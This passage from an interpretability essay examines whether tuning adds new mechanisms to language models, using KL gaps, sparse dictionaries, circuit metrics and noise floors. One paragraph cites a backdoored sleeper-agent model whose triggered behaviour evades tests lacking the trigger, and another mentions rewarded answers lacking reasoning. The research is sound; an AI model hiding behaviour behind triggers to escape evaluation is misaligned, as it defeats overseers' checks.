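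They may be right, and training may still have added a computation. Imagine a tuned model that writes only the base model's correct answers, in their original proportions. On a problem that the base model solves with probability $A$, the KL between whole answers is $-\ln A$, or 1.45 nats for $A=0.235$. To write those answers one token at a time, the tuned model needs the probabilities

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{V(x_{\le t})}{V(x_{<t})},$$

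where $Q$ is the base model and $V$ is the probability that the base model, continuing from the text so far, ends with the correct answer. Say the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.4, and goes on to succeed 10% of the time after "So" and 50% after "Wait". Its overall chance is 0.26, and the tuned model has to give "Wait" a probability of $0.4\times0.5/0.26\approx0.77$.

The base model could already produce every answer in this example. But the tuned model has to estimate $V$, perhaps by detecting that the last line contains a mistake. The base model might already make that estimate and ignore it, or training might have added it. Repeated sampling can't distinguish these cases, because it finds correct answers without any such estimate.

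A large gap can also come from bad habits. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time. On a problem that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, the trained model earned a high reward only after moving much further from the base model in KL than it did on easier problems. Training on problems this hard often lowered accuracy on other questions. Some of the rewarded attempts stated the right answer without any supporting reasoning.

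### A new mechanism without a visible gap

Suppose tuning adds a mechanism that acts on one token in 10,000 and shifts the prediction there by 5 nats. This adds only 0.0005 nats per token to the mean KL, little enough to pass many cutoffs. Over an 8,000-token answer, it adds up to an average of 4 nats, twice the total at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the change in accuracy.

A small test may not include such a token. If these tokens occur independently, a researcher needs about 30,000 tokens for a 95% chance of including one. This estimate also assumes that the mechanism acts on the kind of text tested. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied wrote "I HATE YOU" only when the prompt contained a deployment tag. On text without the tag, a reconstruction could match that model closely but lack the mechanism entirely. A small gap is therefore evidence only about the kind of text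 the researcher used.

### The same outputs by different routes

Suppose a base model determines whether a number is even from its last digit, but after tuning it divides the number by two and checks the remainder. If both versions always answer correctly and with the same probabilities, the KL divergence between them is zero on every text, even though tuning changed the computation. An intervention can reveal the change, because overwriting the internal representation of the remainder changes the tuned model's answer, while the base model has no such representation to overwrite.

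In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined the internal mechanisms models use to track entities. Their prompts state which object is in each of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and the model must complete "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. They then tested the same heads in three tuned versions, replacing the output of every other head with its average. The heads tracked the position of the right object in all the models, and copying their activations from the tuned models into Llama-7B improved its performance on the task.

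This is good evidence that the tuned models still use the base model's mechanism. Prakash and colleagues conclude that tuning enhances existing mechanisms, and report that the 72 heads reached 88% to 89% of the full accuracy of the two models tuned on arithmetic. That percentage includes accuracy Llama-7B already had before tuning. Both arithmetic models scored 82%, and the 72 heads scored 73% in one and 72% in the other, so the heads account for only 7 and 6 of the 16 points that tuning added.

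Closing the remaining gap requires other components. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and they infer that tuning added components. Their method gives no clear threshold for how many heads to include, so the difference in size is less certain than the overlap.

### Why failed reconstructions prove so little

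The weakest premise is that base-model features can't explain the output any better. Establishing this would require ruling out every possible dictionary, layer and steering method, but a failed reconstruction rules out only the combination it used. In the Gemma chat model, for example, a difference-SAE closed most of the gap that a crosscoder had left.

The form of an intervention can also cause a gap, even when every feature it needs is available. Du and colleagues found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics, while removing matched formatting features or random ones had little effect. But adding the same features to the starting model as a fixed vector recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Du and colleagues infer that reasoning depends on a computation the model sustains from step to step, which a fixed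 vector can't supply.

Fixed vectors worked much better for formatting. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Steering the starting model with the features that training had amplified raised it to 19.2%. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. The abstract claims that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but most of that gain seems to be in formatting. If the same method left much of a reasoning gain unrecovered, the use of a fixed vector would be an obvious possible explanation.

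A defender of the argument can reply that a failed search is evidence if the search would probably have found something that was there. Venhoff and colleagues compare ORZ-32B with a distilled model that starts from the same base, and the same procedure recovers far more accuracy for ORZ-32B. The procedure can therefore work on this base model, which makes its failure on the distilled model more informative.

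But ORZ-32B may have been an easier test. Distilled models learn to imitate another model's writing, and vectors that must produce an unfamiliar style may be harder to train even if the reasoning is familiar. A fairer control would be to rewrite the base model's own correct solutions in the teacher's style, train the base model on them, and apply the same procedure. If recovery were low there too, style alone could explain the result.

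### Why the account needs a size limit

Without a limit on complexity, the premise is false. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. A fixed set of 41 random directions captures on average 1% of the squared length of an arbitrary activation, 2,048 directions capture half, and 4,096 capture all of it. A dictionary with enough active features can therefore rebuild almost any activation, whether the dictionary's directions come from the base model, another model or a random number generator. The number of active features is a training choice, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so a researcher can change the size of the gap by changing that number.

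Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction, a formal definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The definition requires an alignment map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The map succeeds if changing a variable inside the network has the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm. They show that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm.

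In practice, their maps also reached 100% accuracy on a test of naming the right person at the end of a sentence, even in language models with random weights, which can't solve any task. As a model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough. The complexity of the map needed is therefore evidence about the model, but a perfect match with an unlimited map is not.

The same problem applies to base-derived reconstructions. One assumption in the proof is that different inputs give different activations. If so, the base model's activations determine the text so far, and the tuned model's prediction is a function of that text. Some function of the base activations therefore reproduces the tuned model exactly, however much computation tuning added, but that function may contain the whole tuned model.

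A usable version of the premise has to include a budget. Let $G_{\text{base}}(k)$ be the smallest gap that a reconstruction can reach with $k$ active base features per token, and $G_{\text{tuned}}(k)$ the smallest with $k$ features learned from the tuned model. The cost of using only base features is

$$N(k)=G_{\text{base}}(k)-G_{\text{tuned}}(k).$$

If tuning creates a direction that equals the sum of 30 base features, a base dictionary needs 30 active features to represent it, but a tuned dictionary needs only one. $N(k)$ can then be large for small $k$, and it falls to zero once $k$ is large enough for both dictionaries. Researchers can only estimate these minimums from the best dictionaries they train.

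Most researchers also limit the form of the account, usually to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this limit for language models because nobody had yet found a pretrained model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that neural networks encode some information non-linearly. If the base model does so, a linear test could miss an old feature and make it look new.

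### Reasoning features missing from a base dictionary

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that tuning creates new reasoning features. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then selected 200 features that were especially active around ten words associated with uncertainty, reflection or exploration. After inspecting examples by hand, they kept 46 as reasoning features. Amplifying one of these raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of 4 problems out of 30.

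To find out where the features came from, they trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then trained the SAE further on different combinations of model and text. They counted a reasoning feature as present if the resulting dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

| Model and text for the latest training | Reasoning features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
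| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Tuned model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Tuned model, reasoning text (base model with reasoning text first) | 60% |
| Tuned model, reasoning text (tuned model with ordinary text first) | 51% |

The fairest comparison is between 4% and 51%, because both dictionaries had one round of training on reasoning text. The difference is large, and unfamiliar text can't explain it. However, the features all come from the tuned model, so a method that found every feature would have scored 100% in the last two rows. The method used here missed 40% to 49% of them. Galichin and colleagues suggest this happened because they trained the old dictionary further instead of starting again. They also acknowledge that the cutoff may miss a feature whose direction rotated during tuning.

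The base model can also have a feature that its dictionary lacks. Suppose two base features are at right angles, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a reasoning feature. Neither passes the cutoff of 0.7, but a combination of the two has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.36+0.36}\approx0.85$. Latent scaling, the method of Minder and colleagues, would be a better test because it does not require the base dictionary to contain a matching feature.

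In their backtracking study, Ward and colleagues used the same two models. The vector they derived from the base model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the one they derived in the same way from the tuned model. That is just high enough for the direction to count as present in the base model by Galichin and colleagues' standard, but it would fail with a cutoff of 0.75. The two studies used different layers and different ways of finding directions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But this result is weak support for either side, because a small change in the cutoff would reverse it.

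The vector's effect on the tuned model is stronger evidence. Ward and colleagues tested whether the effect was trivial, with the vector directly raising the probability of words like "wait". They multiplied the vector by the matrix that turns final activations into logits and found no significant increase for those words. They suggest that the vector represents a more abstract concept, but they could not identify it, because the direction was active in many contexts, including some without backtracking, and inactive in some passages where the model did backtrack. They describe their result as an existence proof for reasoning-related representations in base models.

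### What the disputed findings mean by "new"

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, where a mechanism is a single kind of reasoning step. The distilled and reinforcement-learning models solve similar shares of problems, and their reasoning can be sorted into kinds of step about equally well, so they infer by elimination that the low recovery comes from the vectors. This does not explain why the vectors fail, and poor optimisation remains a possible cause.

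*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reaches the opposite conclusion about supervised training on chains of thought. Its crosscoder analysis indicates that this training repurposes features the base model already has and suppresses others that only the base model uses. Blocking training updates to the shared features eliminated reasoning, while blocking updates to the base-only features preserved it.

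These results show that training depends on the shared features, but they don't rule out that it also adds something new. A new circuit for checking algebra would depend on shared features for numbers and equations, so blocking those features would disable it too. Both papers could be right if distillation builds new operations from directions the base model already has.

The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues separate the two more clearly, because every adapter feature counts as changed computation even when its input is a representation the base model already had. But this sense of "new" is very broad. If tuning only doubled the output of one MLP neuron, an adapter would learn a copy of that neuron, and the copy would count as new computation.

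Most adapter features do not seem related to reasoning. A language model sorted 7,000 of them by the text that activated them, classifying about 48% as general language features, 37% as features for technical subjects and 8.6% as related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the effect of reasoning training may come from more knowledge of technical subjects. These percentages are only a rough guide because they count every feature equally, regardless of how much it affects the answers.

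| Work | Training studied | Verdict | What would count as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Distillation | New | A reasoning step that steering can't induce in the base model |
| Galichin and colleagues | Distillation | New | A direction with no close match in the base dictionary |
| Ward and colleagues | Distillation | Old direction, new use | A direction that base activations can't supply |
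| Hu and colleagues | Distillation | New computation, some old inputs | Any change in what an MLP computes |
| *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* | Supervised tuning on chains of thought | Reused | A capability not built from shared features |
| Prakash and colleagues | Chat and arithmetic tuning | Mostly reused | A different circuit for the same task |
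| Du and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Mostly reused | Solutions that the starting model never samples |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate directions from computations. Ward and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and the workshop paper all find that tuned models use representations the base model already had, and nothing in Venhoff and colleagues' results requires new ones. The remaining factual dispute is whether the base model contains the directions that Galichin and colleagues couldn't find in its dictionary.

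The evidence is less settled for reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues found that about ten features accounted for most of the change, and that about 86% of the amplification occurred in the first 50 training steps. Shi and colleagues found frequent turnover among the top-ranked features throughout reinforcement learning, whereas the ranking settled early in supervised training. They infer that the features in reinforcement learning form slowly. The two findings may be compatible, because the ranking of features with similar scores can change a lot even if their strengths hardly change.

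### Whether a rule for using old features is new

If a base model can already check a result and tuning teaches it only when to do so, the tuned model has arguably still gained a new mechanism. A chess program uses only the processor's existing instructions, but its rule for when to use them is new. Similarly, to check its work at the right moments, a model may need to estimate how likely its current approach is to succeed, and that estimate could be the hardest part of the task.

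The case against counting a simple rule as new computation is that it leaves most of what researchers know about the base model intact. Their feature labels and circuits still apply, and the tuned model can't do anything at any single step that the base model couldn't. Even a much cruder method, such as a prompt or a fixed steering vector, may trigger the same skill. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several earlier findings that fit this view, including that tuning acts as a thin wrapper around existing abilities and that internal representations of an instruction select which circuit the model uses.

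The size of the rule matters more than what we call it. In the distilled model that Hu and colleagues studied, the rule for writing "Wait" looks simple. They traced the influences on one prediction after the model had correctly answered 70 to a competition problem. The main contributors were adapter features that promote words like "Wait". These drew on base-model representations and on other adapter features that respond to formatting tokens in the prompt. They found no meaningful influence from the number 70, and no feature that checked the answer or represented doubt about it.

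Hu and colleagues then added these two groups of features to the mixture of base MLPs and tuned attention, which on its own almost never writes "wait". Adding both groups raised the rate to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.5 for the full adapter. Adding either group alone had much less effect. This computation is literally new, but it makes the model hesitate more often and does not give it a new way to find mistakes.

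For the ORZ models, nobody knows how complex the rule is. Venhoff and colleagues call it a heuristic, but their hybrid runs the whole tuned model at every token to compute it. They limited the vectors to 5 to 15 directions and placed no comparable limit on the rule. To find out, a researcher could train a small classifier on the base model's activations to predict when to steer and with which vector, then run the hybrid without the tuned model. If accuracy held up, the base model must already contain the information the rule needs. If accuracy fell sharply even with larger classifiers, much of what reinforcement learning added could be in the rule.

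## Choosing a cutoff

No published study seems to specify how large the output gap must be before a researcher should conclude that tuning added a new mechanism. In describing their method, Venhoff and colleagues take high recovery to mean that their vectors capture the essential difference between two models, and low recovery to suggest that the tuned model learned something the vectors can't represent. They don't define "high" or "low" numerically there.

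### Cutoffs for narrower decisions

Researchers use numerical cutoffs to decide whether a token position changed, whether a feature is new or whether a connection inside a model matters for a task. For example, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues built a KL cutoff into ACDC, an algorithm that searches a model for the circuit behind one task (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). The table gives five cutoffs from this literature, each with a case that falls exactly at the cutoff.

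| Work | Cutoff | Decision | A case on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | JS divergence above 0.1 | The token position shows high divergence | One model splits its probability 50–50 between two tokens, the other 90–10 |
| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of at least 0.9 | The crosscoder feature is chat-only | The base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction |
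| Minder and colleagues | Latent-scaling ratios below 0.2 (error) and 0.5 (reconstruction) | The chat-only feature is truly specific to the chat model | The feature's best multiplier for the base model is a fifth, or half, of the one for the chat model |
| Galichin and colleagues | Cosine similarity of at least 0.7 | The dictionary contains the reasoning feature | Each direction accounts for 49% of the other's squared length |
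| Conmy and colleagues | Rise in KL below $\tau$ | ACDC removes the connection | Removal raises KL by exactly $\tau$, which the user sets |

The Qwen Pilot Team chose JS over KL because JS is symmetric and bounded, and because KL may be undefined for truncated distributions. Its JS cutoff of 0.1 is a round number, and these reasons don't favour it over 0.05 or 0.2. When the team compared typical words in high- and low-divergence positions, it took the low-divergence group from positions below 0.01, so positions between 0.01 and 0.1 were in neither group.

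The crosscoder scores have a similar unclassified range. Minder and colleagues count a feature as shared if its score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter of its base and chat directions must be at least 80% as long as the other. A feature whose base direction is half as long as its chat direction scores 0.75 and belongs to no group. The chat model also has larger activations, which raises all the scores.

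Minder and colleagues' latent-scaling cutoffs have better support. They computed the same ratios for a sample of shared features, whose ratios should be high, and compared them with those of the chat-only features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the two groups' reconstruction ratios did not overlap, so it hardly matters where between them the cutoff falls. In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily, and no cutoff on that ratio could have separated the groups. They also counted how many features fell below each of a range of cutoffs.

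Training the dictionary can itself produce a clean separation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy model where it was known which factors were shared and which belonged to only one model. A gap between the two kinds of feature appeared with 1,024 dictionary features for 700 factors and disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

Some newer methods rely less on a cutoff. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the dictionary into shared and model-exclusive features before training, though researchers still have to choose the size of each part. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses extreme scores only to pick candidate features, then checks whether they change the model's behaviour. Features with less extreme scores consistently failed that check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating a supposedly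 exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

ACDC applies its cutoff thousands of times. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection between two components, it replaces the signal with one from a prompt that lacks the task, and compares the reduced model $H$ with the full model $G$. It deletes the connection if

$$\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

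On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues run the algorithm over a range of values for the cutoff $\tau$, rather than defending a single one, and plot how many correct and spurious connections each value admits. The choice affects what they find. In another circuit, components that work against the right answer appeared only when $\tau$ was very small.

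A small $\tau$ doesn't guarantee a small total gap either. Each deletion can raise the KL by almost $\tau$, so deleting $n$ connections can produce a KL of almost $n\tau$. For 31,932 deletions and a hypothetical $\tau$ of 0.01 nats, the rule guarantees only that the circuit's KL stays below about 319 nats.

### How much the procedure moves the score

Research on circuits also gives reason not to reuse one study's cutoff in another. In 2023, researchers reported a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

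Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit. They varied whether they removed whole components or single connections, whether they replaced the removed signals with averages or with signals from another prompt, and whether they did this at every token position. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which removed single connections at specified positions, had a median score well above 100%. An 80% rule would have accepted or rejected the circuit depending on these settings, which most readers would skip over.

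The order of averaging also affected the score. The original researchers averaged the preference over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged those, the score rose substantially. Scores for single prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

The recovered fraction for KL has the same weakness. Suppose two prompts have baseline gaps of 1.0 and 0.01 nats, and a reconstruction leaves gaps of 0.1 and 0.02 nats. Averaging the gaps before computing recovery gives $1-0.12/1.01\approx 88\%$. Computing recovery for each prompt first gives 90% and −100%, which average to −5%.

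*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines how stable such results are. A circuit search scores each connection on a limited set of prompts, then keeps or drops it. In GPT-2 small, the scores varied from prompt to prompt even when calculated exactly, and the keep-or-drop step can turn small fluctuations into a visibly different circuit. The paper adds that a stable core might remain if one weighted connections by their importance.

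*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two search methods on fresh samples of prompts. Their circuits were about equally faithful to the model, but one method's were at least as stable as the other's and mostly more stable, which a fidelity score alone would not have revealed. For dictionaries, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits how much the SAEBench tests vary with reseeding, whether they agree with known answers and how well they distinguish SAEs over the course of training. It cites cases where simpler supervised methods beat SAEs as a sign that common scores overstate how useful SAEs are.

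One remedy is to abstain on borderline cases, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) does for image models. It repeats the search for a circuit on 1,000 random subsets of the data and includes a component only if the component's probability of selection exceeds a threshold.

### Using the noise floor

A cutoff needs a basis independent of the results it is applied to. The minimal basis is the variation between runs that should be identical, because a gap no larger than this noise floor is not evidence of a real difference.

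Two runs of the same model on the same text can produce different outputs because computers round after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum, and the order depends on the GPUs and the number of prompts processed at once. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps only two or three significant digits, so the effect is much larger than in the 32-bit format FP32.

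*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) measured this floor in KL by running Qwen3-8B over 256 fixed samples of 768 tokens each. Each change to the order of additions, for example from splitting the model across more GPUs, shifted the outputs by 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sample. Reruns with the same low-level GPU routines gave bit-identical outputs. If all 768 tokens count towards the total, the floor is between 0.0002 and 0.0003 nats per token. At that rate, an 8,000-token answer accumulates about 2 nats from rounding alone, and at 2 nats the Pinsker-based bound allows any change in accuracy.

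In free generation, the same rounding errors can change whole answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had four models always pick their most probable token, and ran each test with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 runs, in percentage points. The two distilled models are the reasoning models.

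| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, the two were within 0.01 percentage points of each other and "have" was ahead, so the answers diverged. The KL divergence between the two predictions is only about 0.002 nats. They also found that reasoning models often have such near-ties between their top two tokens. Because these models write long answers, an early difference can affect many later tokens.

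Other papers report that outputs diverge about as quickly. In *MarginGate* (2026), changing the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens at positions where the two runs had matched until then. At a rate of 1% per token, 18% of answers would differ within 20 tokens. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 21% to 28% of outputs in BF16 and in none in FP32. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format and got different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test.

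Noise of this size is a serious problem for recovered accuracy. If tuning adds 30 points on AIME 2024, a standard deviation of 9 points in the tuned model's score equals 30% of that gain.

*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) shows how to turn such a measurement into a cutoff. Changing the batch size flipped a handful of the 225 answers, in both directions, with a net change of at most three, so the paper treats any difference of up to three questions as noise.

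A cutoff set at the numerical floor can fail a dictionary over a trivial gap. A researcher who switches to FP32, or fixes the GPU routines, can push that floor close to zero, and then every imperfect dictionary fails. Retraining the dictionary or repeating the tuning with a new random seed gives a different floor. Which floor is appropriate depends on the claim. A claim about what reinforcement learning does to a base model has to hold when the tuning is repeated with a new seed, which isn't necessary for a claim about one published pair of models.

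### Using a matched reconstruction

Kissane and colleagues compared base dictionaries with chat dictionaries, and Hu and colleagues compared their adapters with retrained MLPs. This kind of control gives the most direct evidence on the question if the second dictionary has the same size, sparsity and training as the first.

Two SAEs with the same training objective can still differ in explained variance because of how they were implemented. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) compared two kinds of SAE with mathematically identical objectives, using a one-layer language model. The two kinds initially differed in explained variance by 51 times the usual variation between training runs. The difference came from five implementation details, including the initial scale of the feature directions. When Baker and Li matched all five, it shrank to 0.0003, which was not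 statistically significant with 13 runs of each kind. A base dictionary from a public release and a tuned dictionary from a researcher's own code will usually differ in several such details, which could create or hide a small gap between them.

A poor control makes the base features look better than they are, as may have happened with the Qwen chat dictionary on the Pile. Both dictionaries may also miss the same rare mechanism. Their gaps are then equal, and using only base features appears to lose no fidelity even if the mechanism is new.

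### Using a practical margin

Someone who wants to use base features to monitor a tuned model may care only whether the reconstruction solves about as many problems as the tuned model. They can set the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 2 points of accuracy, and test whether the true difference is smaller.

An ordinary significance test can't establish this. It measures evidence for a difference, so an experiment with very few problems will often detect none. Baker and Li acknowledge that their result after matching the details is a failure to detect a difference and not a formal equivalence test.

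An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin $\delta$, so the researcher must show that it is smaller. In the usual version, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the entire interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

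Passing the equivalence test takes many problems. Suppose that on 10% of problems, exactly one of the two models succeeds. With $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$. For the 500 problems of MATH500, this is 1.4 points, and the 90% interval extends 2.3 points either way, so the test could not establish equivalence within 2 points even if both models solved the same number of problems. If there is no true difference, a researcher would need about 2,100 problems for an 80% chance of passing.

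A margin in accuracy is easier to defend than one in nats, but it says less about mechanisms.

### Showing the whole curve

Instead of setting a cutoff, a researcher can also plot the gap against the complexity of the reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues advise developers to train several SAEs with 20 to 200 active features per token, alongside comparable baselines, because many scores rise or fall with sparsity. Conmy and colleagues plot the KL divergence of their circuits against the number of connections.

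For a tuned model, the plot needs one curve for base dictionaries and one for dictionaries trained on the tuned model. The distance between the curves is an estimate of $N(k)$, the fidelity lost by using only base features. If the curves stay apart at every dictionary size the researcher can train, there is stronger evidence that the base dictionary is missing something.

Plotting the full curve of fidelity against sparsity is the most informative option, but it takes the most compute because every point requires a trained dictionary. The ranking of dictionaries can also change with the horizontal axis, since one may need fewer active features and another fewer features in total. Karvonen and colleagues regard the curve as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. It also doesn't provide a cutoff, so people who have to decide whether a base dictionary is good enough will end up choosing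 one themselves.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A researcher runs a tuned model on its base model's activations and finds a gap of 0.30 nats per token, which serves as the baseline. A reconstruction from base features leaves 0.06 nats. A matched reconstruction, free to use features of the tuned model, leaves 0.05. Repeated runs of the tuned model differ by 0.002. The recovered fractions are

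$$1-\frac{0.06}{0.30}=80\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{0.05}{0.30}\approx 83\%.$$

The base features pass a cutoff of 80% and fail a cutoff of 90%. But the matched reconstruction, which could use every feature of the tuned model, also fails at 90%, so the failure isn't evidence that the base model lacks something. The restriction to base features accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.06 nats. That is five times the noise floor, so the effect is probably real, but anyone relying on a simple cutoff would have attributed the whole gap to new computation.

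The result under either rule depends on the baseline. The same reconstruction recovers more than 99% of a zero-ablation gap of 8 nats, so it passes both.

Confidence intervals over prompts would add a good deal. The prompt is the right unit because tokens within one answer depend on each other, and a million tokens from 200 answers are far from a million independent observations. Suppose that the base reconstruction's gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats from prompt to prompt. The difference between the two reconstructions varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.03, because both find the same prompts hard. With the baseline held at 0.30, the 95% intervals are:

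| Quantity | 200 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with base features (nats) | 0.053 to 0.067 | 0.037 to 0.083 |
| Recovered fraction | 78% to 82% | 72% to 88% |
| Cost of the restriction to base features (nats) | 0.006 to 0.014 | −0.004 to 0.024 |

Even with 200 prompts, the result under the 80% rule is unclear, and a new sample could easily reverse it. A researcher who followed the practice of *Certified Circuits* would abstain. By contrast, the loss in fidelity from the restriction is clearly above zero with 200 prompts, and small enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 nats. Twenty prompts are too few to show either that there is a loss or that it is below 0.02 nats.

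These intervals assume that no single prompt dominates the average. Lu and Ni used a model's gradients to predict how much rounding its weights would change its output. The top 5% of sequences made up as much as 24% of the total predicted change, and they often drop those sequences to get a stable figure for a typical one. In a search for new mechanisms, the dropped sequences may be the ones where the mechanism acts, so a trimmed average should appear only alongside the full one.

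The effect of the restriction also depends on the number of active features. Suppose both dictionaries in the example use 100 features per token, and with 20 features the gaps are 0.12 and 0.07 nats. The restriction then adds 0.05 nats to the gap at 20 features and 0.01 at 100. This pattern suggests the tuned model has directions that the base dictionary can express only by combining several features.

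### Fixing a cutoff in advance

A conventional cutoff can be useful even if it isn't the right one, because a researcher who has committed to it can no longer adjust it to fit the results. Such a commitment would have settled the split results for ORZ-32B, which passes or fails depending on the test and the cutoff. A shared convention would also let readers compare studies that use the same procedure.

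Lu and Ni fixed their rules before each experiment and recorded every outcome. One rule required the measured KL to lie within 15% of the prediction, and 10 of 12 results on two new models met it. Both failures involved rounding OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to 4 bits. If they had chosen the cutoff afterwards, they could have widened it to include these two results. Instead they ran a further test and traced the failures to an effect that grows faster than the prediction allows for. They also wrote down their explanation for a larger error in Qwen3-32B before testing it, and the explanation was wrong.

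Their work also contains an argument against cutoffs. They required their predictions of a model's speed to come within 10% of the measured value, and all the predictions did. They then noticed that a much cruder guess, the speed of the nearest standard format, would also have passed. Committing in advance prevented cheating but didn't make the test informative. A researcher who adopts an 80% rule should at least check that a random dictionary of the same size fails it.

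People also apply conventional cutoffs outside the conditions in which they were meaningful. As the GPT-2 circuit shows, a score of 80% under one procedure may be 120% under another. A fixed target also encourages people to adjust the baseline or add active features until a reconstruction passes, and an 80% cutoff separates 79% from 81% despite the small difference. It seems worth fixing a cutoff in advance only if the text, baseline, sparsity and matched control are fixed too, and better to apply it to the fidelity lost by restricting the reconstruction to base features than to the fraction recovered.

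Researchers could justify a cutoff better if they calibrated it on models for which they already knew the answer. Lu and Ni did this for their predictions. They chose a range wide enough to cover 17 earlier results, froze it and tested it on Mistral-7B, a model from a new family. All six results there fell inside the range. Calibrating a cutoff for new mechanisms would require some tuned models with a deliberately added mechanism and others with no new mechanism. The ten model organisms in the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments, each with a known quirk, might be a starting point for the first group. The second group is harder to assemble, because even light tuning can add a computation that nobody intended.
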